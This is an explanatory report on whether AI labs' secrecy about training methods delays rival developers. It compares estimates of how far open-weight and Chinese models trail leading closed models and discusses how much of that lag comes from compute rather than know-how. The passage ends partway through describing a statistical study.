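# How long withholding training methods delays their spread to other AI developers

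## What is being withheld, and what counts as a delay?

A training method is the know-how for building an AI model: the architecture, the data recipe, the training algorithm and the order of the stages. The companies that build the most capable language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, once published much of this know-how in research papers but now keep most of it secret. They do this partly because of competition and partly for safety, since secrecy may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to less careful developers. How much it slows the spread depends on who is ahead and who is catching up. A frontier lab is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and a follower is one that reaches a given capability after a frontier lab has.

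### How a large model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. The network's layout is called its architecture, and most current models use the transformer architecture.

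Developers first collect text and other material, mostly from the internet, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. During pretraining, the network then learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues any text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

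Post-training makes a pretrained model useful. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward can be based on human preferences between answers or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Labs use reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

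Textbooks give this outline, but the labs withhold the details, including the proportions of the data mixture, the choice of practice problems, and the settings that keep a long reinforcement-learning run from collapsing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A developer that fully understands pretraining may therefore still lack the methods behind the latest gains.

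### What the labs keep back

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper in 2020. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with GPT-4 in March 2023, confirmed that the model was a transformer, pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. But OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, along with the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), information about later models is scattered across launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents in which a lab reports its safety tests).

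Little had changed by September 2026. The documents cited here on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models don't give another developer enough detail to rebuild the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safety testing at length but has only a few general sentences on data and training, which mention diverse datasets, a filtering pipeline, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to think before it answers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form under the EU's AI Act, gives a little more detail. In it, the company ticked boxes for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, named one large public dataset (the web archive Common Crawl), and listed three of its own earlier models as sources of synthetic data. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it used more than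 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "proprietary mix" of web data, public and private datasets and synthetic data, and describes post-training mainly by its aim.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the team replaced more than half of the indicators and tightened others, and only seven companies filled in their own reports, down from 14 the year before. A firmer result is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34 indicators on the resources and methods that go into a model. Some of the 34, such as water consumption, would not help a rival, but a company that meets so few can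 have disclosed very little about its training methods.

### Method, weights and access

A lab can keep its training method secret, withhold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), or restrict access to the model running on the lab's own computers. These choices are largely independent.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model without learning how its developer made it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audits what developers disclosed about pretraining in 41 releases. Of the 27 that were open-weight, none described its data well enough for an outsider to replicate it, and none came with training code. The open-weight releases met about 5 of 24 criteria on average, and those of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. The criteria are all-or-nothing, so a release can score low despite much useful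 partial description, and the audit leaves out post-training entirely. Still, these releases disclose far less than a full release does. *Olmo 3* (2025) accompanies the release of what its developers call the model flow, which is every stage, intermediate checkpoint and piece of data needed to create the model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar package of configurations, data mixtures, training code and evaluation protocols.

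A developer can vary access to a model while keeping its weights and training method secret. Anthropic offers a single set of weights under two names, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Limits on access can also protect know-how. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes an Anthropic system card on measures that make the earlier Fable 5 less effective at helping people build frontier language models. A measure that protects one asset may not protect another. For example, OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the weights harder to steal but cannot stop an engineer from telling others how the training worked.

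A follower that wants to build its own model needs compute, data, methods and skilled people, and a published method supplies only one of the four. Skilled people matter partly because they have tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that engineers learn on the job or from colleagues and that written accounts leave out. The four inputs can also partly substitute for one another. A better method raises compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, so a secret method can substitute for a large number of chips. Some methods would be hard for other developers to use even if they were published. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points to innovations that suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software.

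### Why a delay might help

The safety argument for withholding is that it gives labs and defenders time to prepare. Suppose a frontier lab finds that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems. While no one else has such a model, the lab can study it, build safeguards and help defenders repair their software. That period ends when a less careful developer reaches the same capability, which could happen sooner if the method is published. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of high-risk "algorithmic secrets", because these let developers train powerful models with fewer resources. But restriction can delay defenders longer than attackers if the attackers are better at finding substitutes, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of decisions to release or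 withhold weights. The safety argument also depends on the delay being long enough for labs and defenders to do this work.

### Capability lag and secrecy delay

The capability lag is the time between when a leader first reaches a level of performance and when a follower does, whatever the cause. The secrecy delay is the extra time the follower needs because the leader withheld the method instead of publishing it. The two can differ widely. In an invented example, a follower needs four months to obtain chips and data, six months to work out the method unaided, and two months to train the model.

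| Month | If the leader withholds the method | If the leader publishes at month 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader reaches the capability | Leader reaches the capability |
| 4 | Follower has chips and data, but no method | Follower has everything and starts training |
| 6 | Follower works out the method and starts training | Follower reaches the capability |
| 8 | Follower reaches the capability | |

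The capability lag is eight months. With the recipe in hand the follower would still have been six months behind, so secrecy bought two.

Secrecy delayed the follower by two months, even though the follower spent six on the method, because four of those six overlapped with the wait for chips. Commey states the general principle that tasks run in parallel are complete when the slowest one is, while the times of tasks run in sequence add up. If *m* is the time to find the method and *c* the time to assemble everything else, the secrecy delay in this example is *m* − *c*, or zero if *c* is larger. Secrecy would have delayed a follower that already had its chips by the full six months, and would not have delayed one that had to wait seven months for them.

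The example assumes that the follower can use a published method at once. In practice, engineers need time to make it work, so secrecy accounts for a smaller share of the lag than the example suggests. The example also assumes that the follower needs the same number of chips either way. A method that saves compute would also shorten the wait for chips, so withholding it would delay the follower longer than the formula implies.

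Only one column of the table can actually occur, so when a lab withholds its method, outsiders can at best observe the eight months and have to estimate the six. The observed lag is therefore the maximum delay that secrecy could have caused after the leader reached the capability, but it gives little indication of how far below that maximum the true delay is.

### When the clock starts

Measuring either quantity requires a starting date. This can be the date of internal discovery, when the lab first has the method or capability; public release, when outsiders can first use the model; or publication, when someone makes the method public.

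Release can come long after discovery. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's account of spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. The final stage was shorter for GPT-6 Astra, which launched on 3 September 2026, four weeks after the latest date OpenAI gives for its training data (6 August). OpenAI had deployed Astra models internally before the launch.

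Outsiders can usually date only a model's release. If a leader tests its model for six months before release and the follower releases its own immediately, an eight-month lag looks like a two-month one. This error could grow if labs stop releasing their models, because outsiders would then have no release date to measure from. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer on this in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research inside the company, and only a fifth expected public deployment.

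The secrecy delay has this problem too. It is the difference between two arrival dates for the same follower, and one of them depends on when the leader would have published. Suppose the leader found its method two months before month 0 and spent those months training, and the follower already had its chips. If the leader had published on discovery, the follower would have finished at month 0, eight months earlier than it did. If the leader had published at month 0, the follower would have finished only six months earlier. Counting from the publication of a method gives a different quantity, the time a follower needs once it has the method, which is in the right-hand column of the table.

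### The fastest route sets the delay

Withholding a method delays followers only until the method reaches them by the fastest of several routes. These are independent rediscovery (another developer finds the method without the first one's account of it), staff moves and conversation, theft, publication by a rival, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on a capability without the full method).

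Commey writes the follower's wait as the minimum of the times *T<sub>j</sub>*, where *T<sub>j</sub>* is how long route *j* would take. The paper concerns substitutes for withheld weights, but the same arithmetic applies to methods. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month, independently of the others, the rates add up, and the expected wait is shorter than the average for even the quickest route. For example, if rediscovery and staff moves each take one year on average and theft takes two (invented figures again), the rates are 1, 1 and 0.5 a year. They sum to 2.5, so the expected wait is 0.4 years, or a little under five months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen it to six months. Stopping the other two routes and leaving theft open would lengthen it to two years.

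Real routes are less independent than in Commey's model, which leaves out common shocks. For example, a leaked hint that some approach works can speed up rediscovery everywhere at once. The available routes also differ between followers. A rich rival that recruits from the frontier labs has several, while a small university group may have to wait until somebody publishes. The same secret can therefore delay the rival by weeks and the university group by years.

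## How far behind the leaders are open-weight, Chinese and other rival models?

In 2026 most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service the developer controls. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between China and the United States is largely the same gap. Among the top American labs, the lag is usually a few weeks or months. These lags limit how much delay secrecy can have caused, but the limit is uncertain. Two measurements of the same model have differed by a factor of four because the testers chose different tasks.

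### One scale from many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people compare models. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because strong models soon solve nearly all of an easy one and weak models solve almost none of a hard one. Groups that measure the lag therefore combine many benchmarks, usually with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θ<sub>i</sub>, task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is

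p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time, and each further unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed results. Because it also estimates task difficulty, models evaluated on somewhat different tests can be compared on one scale.

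CAISI scores models' capability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its spring 2026 results, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore have a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

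The research group Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the ECI gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, since scores rise more sharply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The leading score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A single number hides a model's particular strengths, and the ECI may underrate Claude models, whose pattern of results differs from other models'.

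### From scores to months

The backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders first reached the follower's present score. The forward-looking gap is the time from the release of today's best model until a follower matches it. Estimating how long a new and dangerous capability will stay limited to a few developers requires the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

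The simplest method needs no statistical model. Analysts measure the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass, say, 50% on a benchmark, and repeat this at every fifth percentage point. At several thresholds, the first closed model was OpenAI's o1-preview and the first open-weight model was DeepSeek-R1, 4.3 months later. Open-weight models have not yet crossed some of the thresholds that closed models have. Leaving out these cases would make the lag behind the most recent closed models look shorter than it is, so careful analysts date each gap by when the open-weight model closed it.

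The backward-looking gap also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than an average over all days.

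Epoch's figure of four months for early 2026 depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. The open-weight model counted as level if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can pass. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

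An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, illustrates the difference between the strict and lenient rules. It scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind under the strict rule. But both scores have margins of error several points wide. If the lenient rule treats K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, which scored about 154, the lag is counted only from 5 February, when GPT-5.3 Codex reached 155.9. K2.6 was then two and a half months behind.

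The average gap in ECI points favours the strict figure. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed by 8 points in this period. The frontier rises 15 points a year, so it takes more than six months to gain 8.

### The main estimates

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures the lag in hacking skills alone. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a program, and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, partly because it used few networks and partly because a model can stall there from poor long-range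 planning as well as lack of hacking skill.

Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). In October 2026, Barry applied the index to GLM-5.3, the successor of GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models by task length, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Closed models' task length is 1.74 times that of open-weight models and doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.74)).

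| Who measured | Follower and leader | When | How | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and leading models | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | ECI; statistical ties count as caught up | About 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Jan to May 2026 | ECI, day by day; statistical ties count as caught up | 4 on average (6 if the follower must score higher) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 2023 to late 2025 | ECI, day by day; scores within one point count as equal | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
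| Independent analysts | Open-weight and closed models | 2026 | Score thresholds on 17 benchmarks | 8 to 10 on private benchmarks, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | April 2026 | Item response theory, with some private benchmarks | About 8 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | July 2026 | 70 short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
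| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, against closed models | Nov and Dec 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on release day | 2 and 6 |
| Independent analysts | Single US labs and the frontier trend | 2024 to Feb 2026 | ECI | Anthropic 1 to 7, xAI 1 to 12, Meta 5 to 20 |

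Epoch AI's average lags of three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese models cover nearly the same years and many of the same models. They differ partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best early open-weight models. Different rules for ties probably also contribute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored about two ECI points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model of mid-2024. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis counted the two as level, so the gap fell to zero for a time. The US–China comparison uses a one-point rule, which would not have counted them as level.

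The rise from three months to four is too small to show that the gap widened. The unrounded average for the earlier period was 3.5 months, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch also changed its procedure slightly, from averaging over levels of the index to averaging over days.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. On the benchmarks in the accompanying technical report, it was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own tests on nine benchmarks and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The CAISI scores below are percentages.

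| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
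| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract visual puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of the top six benchmarks and no more than five points behind on the other two. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the last three, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. Comparing only the top six would support DeepSeek's figure of two months.

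CAISI's weighting also makes V4 Pro look somewhat weaker than it would if every benchmark counted equally. Its model gives equal weight to five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. The three mathematics tests therefore share a fifth of the total, while the visual puzzles and the hacking challenges get a fifth each. Counting only these nine benchmarks, the three on which V4 Pro does badly carry half the weight, compared with a third under equal weighting. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look weak.

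Developers can train for a public benchmark, or accidentally include its questions in the training data, which would explain why V4 Pro does well on SWE-Bench Verified but badly on the private PortBench. This cannot fully explain the results, because the hacking challenges are also public. V4 Pro may be weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks. The mathematics tests could reveal little difference, since all three models in the table score above 90%.

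Faulty hosting is an unlikely cause. CAISI ran the model on its own rented machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. UK AISI's separate tests also put V4 Pro more than two months behind, at five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven in the simulated network. The eight-month figure is the better guide to general ability, while two months may be fair for work that resembles the public tests.

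GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released no more than two months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

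### Kimi K3 and the claim that the gap had closed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. The newsletter Interconnects put the new gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed estimate of six to nine.

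Moonshot's selection favoured its model. It included 24 tests of vision and of work as an agent (carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools), and none of hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. Independent indices gave a wide range of lags:

- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives agent tasks and short coding problems more than half of its weight, placed K3 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These had come out 49 and 37 days earlier, so K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.
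- On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time, Raschka found a lag of 95 days, counted from the release of K3's weights.
- On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. That makes K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

The lags are given as ranges because a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. Comparing the follower with the leading model that scored just below it gives the longer lag, and comparing it with the one just above gives the shorter lag. Fitting a smooth line through each country's best models avoids this problem, and gave lags of 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on the ECI. scaling01 thinks the Intelligence Index measures everyday usefulness and the ECI measures general capability. If that is right, K3 had nearly caught up in routine coding and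 agent work but was still about five months behind overall.

Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes ran only a selection of their tests, and K3's overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so those models could do more in the tests than their public versions allow.

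The forward-looking gap was longer. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, for selected organisations only, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, 5.5 points above K3. At its pace of 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would need almost five more months to match that, on top of the three that had passed since the announcement. The fitted trend gave a total of 8.6 months, and the estimates for Moonshot and Z.ai together ranged from 6.6 to 12.5. On this evidence, a reader who used K3's backward-looking gap of about five months to predict when others would match Mythos Preview would have underestimated the leaders' head start.

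The lag may have been shorter in hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They were referring to GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting unrestricted open-weight models as dangerous, and GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview's skill at the same kind of task. Even so, GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than a forecast based on general capability would have implied.

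### How far rival American labs trail each other

The lead among the top companies changes hands within weeks. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI in November 2025. OpenAI moved slightly ahead in December, Google regained the lead on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI took it back on 5 March. The differences were smaller than the margins of error, so the two companies were effectively level. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, had a score that Google had first passed eight weeks earlier.

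A lab's lag also depends on when in its release cycle someone measures it. Anthropic was 7.1 months behind the general ECI trend in February 2025, but 1.2 months behind later that month, after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google DeepMind has ranged from slightly ahead of the trend to 7.2 months behind, and xAI from 1 to 11.5 months behind. DeepSeek's range, 1.8 to 11.9 months behind, is almost the same as xAI's.

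Meta had fallen 19.5 months behind by February 2026. In April it released Muse Spark, which matched the leading models from two months earlier. A rich company can trail by more than a year and then close most of the gap with one model. Interconnects ranked the labs by their best available models in July 2026 and placed Moonshot third and Z.ai fifth, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The ranking is one observer's judgement, based partly on the Artificial Analysis index that favours K3, but it shows why a lab's nationality and its use of open weights are poor guides to whether it is far behind.

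### Is the gap shrinking?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses separate benchmarks for each. In the reasoning era, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match the first closed model. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

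Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on the choice of starting model. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks matters as much. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the frontier in Epoch's October 2025 analysis and 71 days behind it in Raschka's. In Cloutier and colleagues' analysis, it was only the first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the first months of ChatGPT.

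UK AISI's figures also suggest the gap is shrinking, at least in hacking, where the lag fell from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But UK AISI cautions that its latest comparison covers closed models only up to February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it has seen. Measured by the threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

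Measurements from the autumn of 2026 are inconclusive, ranging from about four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. Mozilla put the ECI gap at five points on 1 September, down from an average of eight in the spring. The frontier usually takes about four months to advance five points. Barry's October figure for hacking, six to seven months, is at the upper end of UK AISI's range from July, but it comes from different benchmarks.

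In Raschka's series, the differences between developers are larger than any trend over time. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. The evidence therefore supports a lag that varies from release to release, with some narrowing in hacking up to mid-2026.

### Errors in both directions

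Some errors make followers look further behind than they are. Testers with private questions often use an open-weight model through a hosting company that promises not to store the questions. Such companies sometimes make subtle mistakes in running a model, which lower its score. This could explain part of the difference between results on private and public benchmarks. Developers of closed models may also have seen some of the private questions, which would make their models' scores too high.

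Testers can also fail to bring out everything a model can do, which is known as weak elicitation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' best performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

The limit on how much text a model may produce can affect its results much more than the prompt does. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that put open models 5.7 months behind on the length of hacking tasks they can complete. When the researchers raised the limit for the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the rate the study found. A low limit reduces the results of both open-weight and closed models,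 but if it affects one group more, the measured lag could be wrong by months in either direction.

Other errors make the lag look too short. Developers of open-weight models seem to train harder for public tests, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that this makes the lag look about four months shorter than it is. That figure is uncertain because all the reasoning tests in the comparison were private, and open-weight models may be weaker at reasoning for other reasons. Even private benchmarks probably make followers look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are, because developers train their models on the kinds of task that are easy to score.

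Release dates also leave out the time that leaders spend testing a finished model. Followers test their models too, but scaling01 suspects that American labs test more thoroughly and that this could add a month to the true gap. Epoch's index covers only models with enough public results, so its frontier excludes models that labs have not released.

Amazon's Ergo illustrates how large this error could be. Raschka's 175-day lag for Ergo is counted from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and scaling01 puts the ECI of the announced Mythos Preview at 161, against 160 for Fable 5. If the February version was already that good, which is uncertain, Ergo was about nine months behind Anthropic instead of six.

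## How much of the lag comes from secrecy and how much from computing power?

Followers trail the leaders partly because they have fewer chips and partly because they lack the leaders' training methods. The chip shortage alone could explain the whole lag of four to eight months. In the main statistical study of the split, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but the study cannot measure the value of the leading labs' current secrets, and some of its compute figures look badly wrong. An upper limit on the delay from secrecy is easier to estimate. A secret that triples compute efficiency delays a follower by at most six to ten months, unless the method does something that extra compute cannot.

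### Why a follower with every recipe can still trail

Training compute depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A follower with the leader's complete recipe and a tenth of its chips must either train for ten times as long or use a tenth of the compute. A run that took the leader three months would take the follower two and a half years.

Chinese developers face a gap of about this size. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). All of China had roughly two million, judging by Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million,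 so the total is uncertain too. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

China's domestic chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI was using a year earlier. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that a lack of compute kept Chinese labs from catching up. The transcript is weak evidence. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, call the remarks only "widely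 attributed" to Liang, and he had a reason to blame a lack of compute because he was raising money that could buy more of it.

Chips alone do not keep a developer at the frontier, however. Meta's AI lab had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as Anthropic, yet two months later it was more than 19 months behind the frontier trend. Its lag probably did not come from a shortage of computing power.

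Secrecy and chip shortages also worsen each other's effects. Labs use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and a follower that doesn't know the training method has to find it by experiment, which takes longer with few chips. Publishing the method would spare the follower some of those experiments, so part of the delay that seems to come from a lack of chips is actually due to secrecy.

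### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from know-how statistically. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They estimated training compute as *c* = 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (mostly weights) in the model and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

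ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>c</sub> log<sub>10</sub>(*c*) + δ<sub>t</sub> + ν<sub>j</sub> + ε

Here *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and the left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The other terms are:

- δ<sub>t</sub>, the period effect, which is the same for all models released in one of three periods and captures progress that the whole field shares.
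- ν<sub>j</sub>, the company effect, which captures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than their compute would predict. This is the "secret sauce". Ten large developers each have their own, and the rest fall into three groups by typical model size.
- ε, the model effect, which is whatever remains.

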